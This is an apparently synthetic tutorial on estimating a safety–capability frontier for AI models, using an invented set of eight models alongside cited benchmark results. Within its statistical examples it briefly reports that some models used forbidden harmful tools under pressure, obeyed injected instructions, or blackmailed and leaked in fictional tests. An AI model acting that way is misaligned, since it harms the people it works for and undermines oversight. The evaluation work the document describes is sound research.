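# Estimating a safety–capability frontier from a handful of models

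## What a safety–capability frontier is, with an example of eight models

A safety–capability frontier is a curve that gives, for each level of general ability, the highest safety an AI model could reach with today's methods. Analysts estimate it from a scatter plot in which each dot is one model. The horizontal axis shows the capability score, which is the model's result on tests of general ability such as science questions or coding problems. The vertical axis shows the safety score, which is the model's result on a safety measure such as how often it refuses harmful requests. Higher is better on both axes, so the most desirable models are towards the top right.

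A safety score is hard to judge without the capability score beside it. AgentHarm, a test of whether a model will carry out harmful multi-step tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on this test. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score but the second-lowest score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Its safety score may well be partly due to inability. A much more capable model with a somewhat lower safety score could be the result of more careful safety work, but an analyst can only see this by asking what safety score was attainable at each model's capability level.

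### Eight invented models

The table lists eight invented models, few enough to check every calculation by hand. Safety is the percentage of 200 test items that a model passed.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Items passed | Models that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 94 | 188 | none |
| B | 42 | 85 | 170 | C, E |
| C | 48 | 91 | 182 | none |
| D | 55 | 78 | 156 | E |
| E | 62 | 88 | 176 | none |
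| F | 81 | 70 | 140 | none |
| G | 85 | 60 | 120 | H |
| H | 90 | 66 | 132 | none |

One model dominates another when it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. C dominates B because it is both more capable and safer. The models that no other model dominates are commonly called the Pareto front. Here they are A, C, E, F and H, and each step along the front from A to H gains capability but loses safety. The same rule works for any number of scores. *Prompting with the human-touch* (2026) uses it to find the Pareto front among models that outline bones and muscles in CT scans, compared on three measures.

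No model has a capability score between 62 and 81, and across that gap the best safety score drops 18 points, from E's 88 to F's 70. Such gaps are not unusual, because developers tend to release models in a few sizes.

Small sets of models, such as these eight, can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 when they had 18 models. When they drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The same thing can happen when comparing capability with safety. In the invented set, the rank correlation between capability and safety is −0.86, so the downward slope is fairly clear, but the exact position of the upper edge is much less clear.

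### The attainable frontier and the estimated frontier

The attainable frontier is the highest safety that current methods could produce at each capability level, whether or not anyone has built such a model. The estimated frontier is a statistical estimate of that curve, based on existing models. Nobody observes the attainable frontier directly. Simar and Wilson (2013), in *Statistical Approaches for Nonparametric Frontier Models*, make the same point about firms. The set of attainable results is unobserved, so researchers have to estimate both that set and a firm's efficiency from a sample.

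An undominated model is only one that no other model in the sample beats. F is undominated, but only G and H are more capable, and both scored lower on safety. If the developers of all three models were careless, a careful developer might reach a safety score of 80 at F's capability, and nobody could tell this from the plot.

A single model can also determine a large part of the curve. Without E, the highest recorded safety among models with a capability of 62 or more falls from 88 to 70.

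Measuring against the best observed units comes from economics. In 1957 the Cambridge economist Michael Farrell compared producers with the best observed practice. *The Tale of Two Research Communities* (Førsund and Sarafoglou, 2003) recounts that most earlier statistical work on production had relied on average performance. Economists later extended Farrell's work with regression, and management scientists extended it with mathematical programming, according to *Farrell's technical efficiency measurement* (Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell, 2004). Analysts today therefore choose between envelope methods, which wrap a curve around the outermost dots, and regression methods, which fit a curve to all the dots and allow for scatter.

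Farrell's own method is an envelope method. It joined the best-practice units with straight segments and measured every other unit by its distance from them (Førsund, Kittelsen and Krivonozhko, 2007, *Farrell Revisited*). Førsund and Sarafoglou call the resulting curve the most pessimistic specification, because it stays as close to the observations as possible. Farrell first considered deriving the benchmark from engineering knowledge, but chose observed practice because it was more practical. Someone analysing AI models is in a similar position, since no engineering theory gives the maximum safety of a model with capability 72.

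Farrell's producers turned inputs such as land and labour into output, and more input allows more output. However, developers want both capability and safety, so a frontier between the two normally slopes down.

An ordinary least-squares line through the eight models gives a safety of about 79 at capability 62, where E scored 88. The line may describe a typical model fairly well, but it is a poor estimate of the highest safety possible at a given capability.

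### Frontier, shortfall and noise

Two things separate a model's measured safety from the attainable frontier, and most of the difficulty in estimation comes from telling them apart:

measured safety = frontier − shortfall + noise

In symbols, sᵢ = f(cᵢ) − uᵢ + vᵢ, where sᵢ is the measured safety of model i, cᵢ is its capability and f is the attainable frontier. The shortfall uᵢ, which economists call inefficiency, is how far the model's true safety lies below the frontier. It is zero or positive because no model can be safer than the safest attainable one. The noise vᵢ is the measured score minus the score that unlimited testing would give, and it can be positive or negative.

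Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, introduced this split between a symmetric error and a one-sided one. They gave the example of a farmer who loses a crop to drought or storm, whom older methods would score as inefficient rather than unlucky. For a model that takes a 200-item test, luck is mostly the choice of items. At a pass rate of 70%, the standard error is about three percentage points.

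Because of measurement error, F's score of 70 could have more than one explanation. The attainable frontier at capability 81 may be 78, in which case F falls 8 points short and the test measured it exactly. Or the frontier there may be 68, in which case F is on the frontier and scored two points too high because it happened to draw easy items. In the second case, F's dot lies above the attainable frontier, which is impossible for a true score but ordinary for a measured one.

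Examining F more closely can't settle which account is right, so every estimator relies on an assumption. Estimators without the noise term treat every observed result as attainable and the whole distance to the frontier as shortfall. Researchers call them deterministic, though Simar and Wilson regret the word because the data are still a random sample. An analyst who keeps the noise term has to assume something about how noise and shortfall are distributed, and needs enough models for the shape of the scatter to be informative. Aigner and colleagues wanted the noise term partly because earlier frontier fits were extremely sensitive to outliers. Both choices are problematic with only eight models.

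The noise term does not include flaws in the test itself, so "true safety" in the equation means only the score a model would get if this particular test were infinitely long. On R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe, Wang and colleagues calculated that answering "unsafe" every time earns a headline score of 0.690, above the scores of five of the 21 models they tested. A longer test of the same kind would still have that flaw. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore distinguishes between observed, audited and latent true alignment.

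### What people use a frontier for

The frontier is probably most often used to ask whether a model is safe for its capability. Ranking models by shortfall can reverse their ranking by safety score. For example, D scored higher on safety (78) than F (70), but E is more capable than D and scored ten points higher than D, so D very likely has a sizeable shortfall, while there is no such evidence for F.

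Real models do differ this much at similar capability. Wang and colleagues adjusted the safety scores of 41 models for their scores on GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On a test of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, roughly a third of the remaining differences in rank were associated with the company that made the model. On resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, the share was over half. They warn against a causal reading, and some companies contributed only three or four models. Still, the results suggest that shortfalls are large enough to be worth estimating.

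People also want to know whether making a model safer makes it less capable. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* defines the alignment tax as the capability a model loses when its developer brings it to a fixed safety target, which is a horizontal distance on the plot. Among the eight models, an analyst who raises the required safety from 88 to 91 must choose C instead of E and loses 14 points of capability. This difference is only a rough guide to the tax, because C and E presumably differ in many ways besides their safety training.

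Comparisons are cleaner when they start from a single model. *SafeRI* (2026) reports results for several safety methods applied to Qwen3.5-9B, an image-and-text model. The table gives the average scores for safety and general ability.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Safety | General ability | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 86.56 | 67.85 | – |
| SafeRI, which intervenes selectively | 88.88 | 67.64 | −0.21 |
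| An adjustment that is always on | 89.41 | 60.44 | −7.41 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 88.85 | 44.95 | −22.90 |

SafeRI dominates direct preference optimisation, a common way of training models on pairs of better and worse answers. The safety difference of 0.03 is surely too small to matter, but the difference in general ability is over 22 points. So the tax depends heavily on the method, and the attainable frontier reflects the available method with the lowest tax. On the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, both averages rose by 1.16 points, so there was no tax. This fits the advice in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) to measure safety and usefulness jointly instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

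In some data, the dots do not slope down. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, finds that models which follow instructions better are generally safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) finds a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular capability rating. However, correlations describe the average trend, and the upper edge of the dots can slope down even when that trend is flat.

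The edge itself can depend on one model. Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *HearsayBench*, scored 15 models on advice to people in constrained circumstances, such as statelessness. GPT-6.1-Sol came first both on the safety of its advice (3.08 out of 5) and on whether the person could act on it (4.17), so on these two scores it dominates the other 14 and the Pareto front is a single point. Remove it, and the front consists of Gemini-3.1-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, with the second safer and the first more useful. A trade-off has appeared. (The paper's label for the usefulness score is "Capability", but it is not a measure of general ability, so this is an illustration of dominance more than a safety–capability frontier.)

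Finally, an analyst may ask whether the frontier has moved. A new model that is clearly safer than the old curve at its own capability is evidence that it has, but one that is more capable and less safe than its predecessor may just sit further along the same curve. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested code written by 32 models from seven families, following each family over three releases. In every family, the newest release produced more code that both worked and passed the security tests than the first release, although security still lagged behind functionality. This is real progress in absolute terms, but it is weaker evidence that the frontier has moved, because a score that counts only working code can rise through capability alone.

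### Two test questions

We can see how the estimators differ by using the invented models to estimate the safety attainable at capability 72 and at capability 95.

Capability 72 lies in the gap between E and F. If attainable safety does not rise with capability, and if the measured scores are exact, then attainable safety there is at least 70, which is F's score. E's score of 88 is the natural upper guess, though the true value could be higher if E falls short of the frontier. A straight line from E to F gives about 78.5, but the data are equally compatible with a sharp drop just after 62 and with a plateau that ends just before 81.

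Capability 95 is beyond the most capable model. Extending the line from F through H gives a safety of about 64, and extending the one from E through H gives about 62. These estimates are not reliable just because they are close. Both assume that safety keeps declining at a pace seen among weaker models, and there is no model at 95 or above to provide a lower bound. Developers face this second kind of question when they decide whether to build or release a model more capable than any before it.

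## Preparing the scores: axes, direction, error bars and which models to include

The eight invented models came with ready-made scores. Before fitting a curve to real models, an analyst has to choose a capability scale, orient the safety measure so that higher means safer, add error bars and decide which models to include. Any of these choices can move the frontier by several points.

### The capability axis

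Developers report results on dozens of benchmarks, but a single benchmark rarely separates all the models in a set, because weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark and strong models all score near 100 on an easy one. Most analysts therefore combine several benchmarks into one number.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combines benchmark scores into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. The paper puts the scores in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, and rescales each column to mean 0 and variance 1. The first principal component, PC₁, is a list of 12 weights, and model i's capability score is (B·PC₁)ᵢ. Across 26 chat models, this component captured 70.8% of the variance in the benchmark scores. The capability scores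 it lists range from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct.

With only two benchmarks, the method needs no software. If the two correlate positively, their weights are equal, so the component is the average of the standardised scores, up to a constant factor. The capability measure that Wang and colleagues built from MMLU and GPQA is an average of this kind.

The method has drawbacks for small sets of models. Zero is the average of whichever models are in the matrix, so adding a model changes the other models' scores. Every model also needs a result on every benchmark. Eight models are too few to estimate 12 weights well, so it is usually better to take the weights, or a finished index, from a larger set.

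Item response theory, which comes from human testing, copes better with missing results. It treats ability as a hidden quantity θ and models the chance that model m passes item j as

P(pass) = σ(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The difficulty bⱼ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing item j. The discrimination aⱼ sets how sharply that chance rises with ability around that point. For an item with a = 2 and b = 1, a model with ability 0 passes 12% of the time, one with ability 1 passes 50% and one with ability 2 passes 88%. Because the fit estimates each item's difficulty, models that took different items are still scored on the same scale.

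*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute, is the largest application of the method to safety tests, covering 192 models and eight benchmarks. Its θ measures safety, so it belongs on the vertical axis. For capability, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies nearly the same formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items. It uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model–benchmark pairs. Principal component analysis could not use such sparse data without first estimating the missing scores.

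The formula depends only on differences between ability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. The research group Epoch AI, which publishes an index built this way, sets the scale by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). Ten points is therefore defined only as half the gap between those two models. Stretching one part of the scale would keep the models in the same order but change a convex hull.

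Both methods assume that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but keep the assumption for simplicity. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The choice of benchmarks also matters, though perhaps only moderately. *Messier* (2026) fitted a latent scale to a separate collection of agent results, and its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. That is good agreement overall, but models ranked next to each other, such as F and G, could easily swap places.

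Eight models are too few to fit an item response model from scratch. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models in half, used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items of AdvBench (a test of refusals), and refitted those items on the other half. The items showed only 28% of the discrimination estimated on the first half. Adding mild prior assumptions raised this to 68%, but the study had far more models than most analysts will have. With a small set, it is sensible to take item parameters from a published calibration and estimate only the models' abilities.

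### The safety axis

Many safety tests measure failures, such as the percentage of attacks that succeed. The analyst has to subtract these scores from 100 before plotting them, or the most dangerous model will appear to be the safest.

Safety tests are less suited to averaging than capability tests because they correlate much less with one another. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a single factor explained 47% of the variance between models' safety abilities, and three factors explained 77%. They call the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The first two were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, had a correlation of about −0.7 with scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests. In an average of all these tests, opposing scores partly cancel out, and the result depends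 on how many tests of each kind are included. Plotting each safety quality separately against capability is easier to interpret, even if it takes three plots.

### Which way the frontier slopes

Farrell's producers can always leave some of their land unused, so the frontier at input c is the highest output among all producers that use c or less, and it never falls as c increases.

Using capability as the input in this rule gives the highest safety score among models with capability c *or less*. Model A, the least capable and safest of the eight, is included at every level from 30 upwards, so the frontier is a flat line at 94. This implies that a model of capability 90 could score 94 on safety, although no model above capability 62 scored more than 70.

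Capability is a benefit here rather than an input, so the frontier at capability c should be the highest safety among models with capability c *or more*. H has a safety of 66 at capability 90, so 66 is presumably attainable at 85 too, because a developer can usually make a model less capable without making it less safe.

| Capability c | Wrong rule (capability ≤ c) | Right rule (capability ≥ c) |
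|---|---|---|
| 30 | 94 | 94 |
| 48 | 94 | 91 |
| 62 | 94 | 88 |
| 72 | 94 | 70 |
| 81 | 94 | 70 |
| 90 | 94 | 66 |

The mistake is easy to notice when it produces a flat line at the top of the plot. It is harder to see when the more capable models are also the safer ones, because the wrong rule then draws a rising staircase that looks like a textbook production frontier. The right rule draws a level line at the safety of the best model. When safety rises with capability in this way, it is worth checking whether the safety test demands skill, since a weak model may be unable to match a strong one on it however careful its developer is.

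Software for production frontiers usually requires inputs and outputs. Safety and capability should both be entered as outputs, with the same input, such as 1, for every model.

### Error bars

If each item is simply passed or failed, and the items are independent draws from a large pool, the standard error of a pass rate p on n items is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score, along with the number of items. Model F scores 0.70 on 200 items, so its standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30/200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points.

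| Model | Safety | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 1.7 |
| B | 85 | 2.5 |
| C | 91 | 2.0 |
| D | 78 | 2.9 |
| E | 88 | 2.3 |
| F | 70 | 3.2 |
| G | 60 | 3.5 |
| H | 66 | 3.3 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so F's interval runs from roughly 64 to 76. Standard errors are largest at the capable end of the plot because a pass rate is most variable near 50%. Developers most want an answer at that end. Noise also tends to push an estimated frontier upwards.

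The standard error of a difference between two models is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). E and F differ by 18 points with a standard error of 4.0, so the drop across the gap is real if the test is sound. C scored only three points higher than E, with a standard error of 3.1, so E may actually be at least as safe as C. In that case E dominates C, and C does not belong on the front. H's dominance over G is also doubtful, because they differ by six points with a standard error of 4.8.

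When all the models were tested on the same items, comparing them item by item reduces the standard error of the difference between two scores, because the models share some of the luck in which items were chosen. Miller gives this standard error as √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂), where r is the correlation between the two models' item scores. With r = 0.5, the standard error of the difference between C and E falls from 3.1 to 2.2 points, which is still too large to make the three-point lead convincing.

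The simple formula is unreliable at the extremes. A model that passes all 200 items gets a standard error of zero, although that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5% at the 95% level. Perfect scores do occur. When Wang and colleagues tried a single jailbreak prompt on 22 models, 11 refused every request. They switched to an average over three prompts, and no model had a perfect score.

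The formula gives too small an error when items are related, as they often are. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage. Safety tests also have groups of related items. The 5,874 tasks in *PropensityBench* are 979 scenarios, each run under six kinds of pressure. For GPT-4o, which took the harmful option in 46.1% of cases, treating the tasks as independent gives a standard error of about 0.7 points. If all six versions of a scenario always had the same outcome, the standard error would be 1.6 points.

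Repeating the test on the same items captures only part of the uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. *PropensityBench* reports a spread of 0.4 points for GPT-4o over three runs, which reflects prediction noise alone. More runs would reduce prediction noise but not data noise. Miller also warns against lowering a model's temperature (the setting for randomness in its answers) to remove prediction noise, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase data noise.

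Several other errors don't appear in the formula at all.

Judge error is probably the most common kind of error, because another language model often decides whether an answer was safe. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two rates, which here are the share of safe answers it marks safe (q₁) and the share of unsafe answers it marks unsafe (q₀). If p is the true share of safe answers, the expected score is q₁p + (1 − q₀)(1 − p). With q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.90, model A's score of 94 would become about 90 and model G's 60 would become 61, so the frontier would look flatter than it is. An analyst can correct this with a sample of answers that people have also labelled, provided that the two rates are the same for every model. The rates may differ between models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels on the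 results of attacks and found that accuracy was often close to chance and varied widely between the attacked models.

The wording of a test can affect scores even more, and binomial error bars don't capture this effect. *PropensityBench* gave its harmful tools innocuous names in one version, leaving their functions and the explicit warnings unchanged. With the new names, o4-mini's rate of using the tools rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose by less than a percentage point. o4-mini fell from third safest of 12 models to fifth.

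The capability scores also have errors, which move dots sideways. These errors matter little where the frontier is flat but a great deal at E. If E's true capability were 60 instead of 62, the highest recorded safety at capability 62 would be 70.

### Which models to include

Developers release the same model in several sizes, snapshots and reasoning settings, and these variants tend to behave alike. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared 8,911 pairs of models and found 41 pairs that a 40-item test could not tell apart on any benchmark. In 24 of these pairs, both models came from the same developer. The full set of 192 models included 36 Qwen models, so it held much less independent information than 192 unrelated models would.

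Each variant of a model shows a combination of capability and safety that somebody has reached, which is a reason to keep it when drawing an envelope. When estimating the curve's uncertainty, though, all the variants from one developer should be treated as a group. A simple check is to leave out one developer at a time and redraw the curve. Wang and colleagues applied the same check to the correlation between two safety tests across 18 models, and it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer they dropped.

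Capability and safety scores should also come from the same version of a model under the same settings. It is easy to combine a capability score at maximum reasoning effort with a safety score at the default, but the resulting point describes a configuration that nobody can run. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) had to use the highest published capability score in each model family because its records did not identify an effort level for every model. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by testing every model themselves on the same 500 MMLU and 198 GPQA questions instead of using developers' published scores.

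On InjecAgent, a test of whether agents obey instructions hidden in the data they read, the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. A score based only on valid outputs can overstate the safety of a model that often produces invalid ones, so Wang and colleagues also calculated what the scores would be if every invalid output were safe and if every one were a successful attack.

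Release dates matter because the attainable frontier depends on the methods available at the time. An envelope for today's frontier can include older models, since what they achieved is still achievable. Older models are more of a problem in a regression, where outdated methods look like shortfall. Comparing the frontier at two dates requires a cut-off for each. The relationship between the axes can also depend on which models are included. Among Wang and colleagues' original 21 models, all from 2024–25, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks was −0.44. Among the 19 models they added later, it was +0.07, although with so few models chance could explain the difference.

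### Whether any trade-off is visible

A useful check before fitting anything is whether the more capable models are less safe. However, two sets of about the size considered here show that this check can establish little.

*PropensityBench* gives an agent a task and two tools for it, one safe and one harmful, and explicitly warns against using the harmful one. The safe tool always returns an error. The agent then receives up to 12 messages that increase the pressure, for example by shortening a deadline, and the test records whether the agent ever uses the harmful tool. Across 12 models, the rate of harmful tool use ranged from 10.5% for o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between safety and capability was about 0.10, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.50 to 0.64, so the data are compatible with either a substantial trade-off or a substantial benefit. The capability measure was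 also a rating based on users' preferences, and Ren and colleagues found that an earlier version correlated at only 0.62 with their capability component.

*AgentPerturb* measures robustness to faulty information, which is more a part of reliability than of harm avoidance. Xu and colleagues took 25 tasks from each of two agent benchmarks, APEX-Agents (professional work) and Toolathlon (software tools), and altered each task in 12 ways, such as deleting part of the user's request or adding an error to a policy document. They measured the percentage of its original score that each model lost. Across ten models, the more capable ones tended to lose less, but neither rank correlation (about 0.30 and 0.36, calculated from the published scores) was statistically significant. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would miss most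 moderate relationships.

The frontier could slope downward even if the correlation were precisely estimated to be near zero. Suppose three careless developers add models to the invented set, with capabilities of 32, 38 and 45 and safety scores of 55, 63 and 52. The rank correlation shrinks from −0.86 to −0.11, but the Pareto front doesn't change because C dominates all three new models.

*AgentPerturb* contains a real example. On APEX-Agents, where the correlation is positive, three models are undominated: Kimi-K3 (capability 60, loss 2.5%), GPT-5.6-Sol (61, 5.7%) and Claude Opus 5 (63, 15.8%). Among these three, more capability goes with less robustness, but they span only three points of capability and the scores rest on 25 tasks, so the pattern may well be noise. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 5 is both the most capable and the most robust of the same ten models, so it is the only undominated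 model and there is no trade-off to draw.

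## Monotone envelopes: the free disposal hull and isotonic regression

The simplest estimate of the frontier is the rule from the previous section, the highest safety score among the models with capability c or more:

S(c) = max{sᵢ : cᵢ ≥ c}

Economists call this curve the free disposal hull. Deprins, Simar and Tulkens (1984) introduced it in *Measuring labor-efficiency in post offices* to study how well Belgian post offices used their staff. They compared it with two older methods, a fitted formula and Farrell's convex hull, which both assume more about the frontier's shape.

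### Drawing the hull

The analyst can draw the hull by sorting the models from most to least capable, then going down the list and recording the highest safety score so far at each model.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Highest so far | Capability levels covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 90 | 66 | 66 | above 85, up to 90 |
| G | 85 | 60 | 66 | above 81, up to 85 |
| F | 81 | 70 | 70 | above 62, up to 81 |
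| E | 62 | 88 | 88 | above 55, up to 62 |
| D | 55 | 78 | 88 | above 48, up to 55 |
| C | 48 | 91 | 91 | above 42, up to 48 |
| B | 42 | 85 | 91 | above 30, up to 42 |
| A | 30 | 94 | 94 | up to 30 |

The result is a descending staircase: 94 up to capability 30, then 91 up to 48, 88 up to 62, 70 up to 81 and 66 up to 90. Each new high in the fourth column marks an undominated model, so the same pass through the list also finds the Pareto front. (If two models tie on capability, the safer one should come first, or the other may wrongly appear undominated.)

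For the two test questions, the hull gives a safety of 70 at capability 72 and no estimate at 95. An analyst could get a higher figure by joining the corners of the staircase with straight lines, but that requires a further assumption about the frontier's shape between models.

A model's estimated shortfall is its vertical distance to the hull, which is 10 points for D and 6 each for B and G. The other five models have an estimated shortfall of zero, although an undominated model may still fall short of the attainable frontier.

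### The assumption of free disposal

The hull assumes that if a model with a given capability and safety exists, a model with lower capability, lower safety or both is also possible. This is hardly controversial for safety, since a developer can always make a model less safe. It is more doubtful for capability, because it implies that someone could weaken E, with capability 62 and safety 88, to capability 50 without losing any safety.

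This assumption is plausible if the developer weakens E by withholding tools or limiting answer length. It is less plausible if the developer trains a smaller model, which may not recognise a disguised harmful request. It is therefore most plausible for tests like AgentHarm, where a failed attempt counts as safe, and least plausible for tests where good behaviour takes skill.

If free disposal fails, the hull can be too high even when every score is exact. Suppose the best attainable safety is 88 at capability 62 but only 84 at capability 55, because weaker models miss some of the disguised requests. The hull still gives a safety of 88 at capability 55. One check is to weaken a capable, safe model in the way that matters for the decision and test it again.

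The hull also ignores cost, so it may include attainable points that nobody would pay for. Simar and Wilson describe free disposal as the assumption that producers can always waste resources, even when doing so makes no economic sense. People who choose a less capable model usually want a cheaper one, but E without its tools may cost as much to run as E with them.

### Rescaling the axes

The scale of a capability index is partly arbitrary, as the previous section explained. This matters less for the hull than for most other estimators, because applying a strictly increasing function to either axis doesn't change which models are undominated.

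If g is strictly increasing, then g(x) ≥ g(y) exactly when x ≥ y, and g(x) > g(y) exactly when x > y. Dominance depends only on such comparisons, so the rescaling preserves every dominance relation between models and creates no new ones. *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* (2018) states this result for two objectives, and Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues prove it for any number of objectives in *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026).

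The whole staircase carries over to the rescaled scores too, as *Random Pareto front surfaces* (2024) shows for fronts in general. An analyst who rescales the scores, draws the hull and converts it back will get the original hull. Replacing the eight capability scores with the ranks 1 to 8 would change the widths of the steps, but F's step would still begin just after E and end at F.

The function has to be strictly increasing. If a test reported every safety score above 90 as 90, A and C would tie on safety, C would dominate A because it is more capable, and A would drop off the front. Changing the benchmark weights in a capability index is not a rescaling either, because it can change the order of the models.

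The sizes of the shortfalls also depend on the scale. B and G both fall 6 points short of the hull. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, B's shortfall is 0.58, more than twice G's 0.26. The choice of scale is partly a matter of convention, so an analyst who ranks models by shortfall should say which scale the ranking uses.

### Isotonic regression fits the average

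Isotonic regression also produces a descending staircase, and it is easy to mistake for an envelope. It finds the values x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ, one for each model in order of capability, that minimise the sum of squared differences Σ(sᵢ − xᵢ)². (Strictly, "isotonic" refers to an increasing fit and "antitonic" to a decreasing one, but many people use the first word for both.)

The usual way to compute it is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955) gave an early version for decreasing sequences in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information*. Constance van Eeden developed a more general theory at about the same time, according to *Isotone Optimization in R* (de Leeuw, Hornik and Mair, 2009). The algorithm goes through the models from left to right. Whenever a score is higher than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with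 their average. It then compares the new average with the value to its left and, if the average is higher, pools those as well.

In order of capability, the safety scores are 94, 85, 91, 78, 88, 70, 60 and 66.

1. B's 85 is below A's 94, as it should be, but C's 91 is above B's 85. Pooling B and C gives 88 for both, which is still below 94.
2. D's 78 is below 88, but E's 88 is above D's 78. Pooling D and E gives 83 for both, which is below 88.
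3. F's 70 is below 83 and stays as it is.
4. G's 60 is below 70, but H's 66 is above G's 60. Pooling G and H gives 63 for both, which is below 70.

The fitted values are 94, 88, 88, 83, 83, 70, 63 and 63.

| Model | Safety | Free disposal hull | Isotonic fit | Residual | Fit shifted up 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 94 | 94 | 0 | 99 |
| B | 85 | 91 | 88 | −3 | 93 |
| C | 91 | 91 | 88 | +3 | 93 |
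| D | 78 | 88 | 83 | −5 | 88 |
| E | 88 | 88 | 83 | +5 | 88 |
| F | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 75 |
| G | 60 | 66 | 63 | −3 | 68 |
| H | 66 | 66 | 63 | +3 | 68 |

Ayer and colleagues worked with counts of successes and trials, which suits test scores. Pooling counts gives more weight to models tested on more items. B and C together passed 352 of 400 items, or 88%. If C had taken 600 items and passed the same 91% of them, the pooled figure would be 716 of 800, or 89.5%. The pooled rate is the maximum likelihood estimate if each model's true safety is no higher than that of any less capable model. That would be true if every model were on a falling frontier, but it is often false when some developers are more careful than others.

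When shortfalls differ, the fit estimates the average safety of models at a given capability. De Leeuw and colleagues point out that least squares approximates the mean, and that other penalties give the median or another quantile. The hull and the fit agree at A and F only because the algorithm didn't pool either with a neighbour. Elsewhere the fit runs between the better model and the worse one, so C, E and H lie above it.

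The difference grows when there are more poor models. Adding the three careless developers' models from the previous section doesn't change the hull. But the algorithm now pools all the models from capability 32 to 62 and gives them a fitted value of 73. The fit at C was 88 before, and it drops even though the safety that C's developer could achieve has not fallen.

The two methods are nevertheless closely related. Keshvari and Kuosmanen (2013), in *Stochastic non-convex envelopment of data*, showed that the free disposal hull is isotonic regression with the added constraint that no observation lies above the curve. For the original eight models, the unconstrained fit has a sum of squared residuals of 86. The constraint raises it to 172, the smallest sum possible for a non-increasing curve with no model above it.

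Like the hull, the isotonic fit depends only on the order of the capability scores. *Centered Isotonic Regression* (2017) notes that the algorithm does not take the horizontal values as input. But rescaling the safety axis changes the fit, because the average of two transformed scores is not the transform of their average. Averaging D and E on the log-odds scale, for example, gives them a shared value of 83.6 instead of 83.

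### Shifting the average up to the frontier

An average curve can be a first step towards a frontier. If the mean shortfall from the frontier is the same at every capability level, average safety is the frontier minus a constant, and the analyst only needs to find that constant. The usual solution, which Kuosmanen, Johnson and Saastamoinen (2015) trace to Winsten in 1957 in *Stochastic Nonparametric Approach to Efficiency Analysis*, is to move the whole curve up by the largest residual, so that it touches the model furthest above the average.

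In the example, E has the largest residual, 5 points, and the last column of the table shows the shifted curve. E is now the only model on the frontier. The other seven have estimated shortfalls from 2 points (C and H) to 10 points (D), whereas the hull gave five models a shortfall of zero. Keshvari and Kuosmanen consider this sharper distinction between units an advantage when the data contain no noise.

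The shift relies on three assumptions, all questionable for AI models. The first is that E has no shortfall. If E could have been safer, the whole curve is too low by the same amount, other things being equal.

The method also assumes that E's score contains no luck. Because D and E form a block of two, the 5 points are half the difference between their scores. Their standard errors are 2.9 and 2.3 points, as given in the previous section, so half the difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points. This figure understates the uncertainty because E's residual was selected as the largest of eight.

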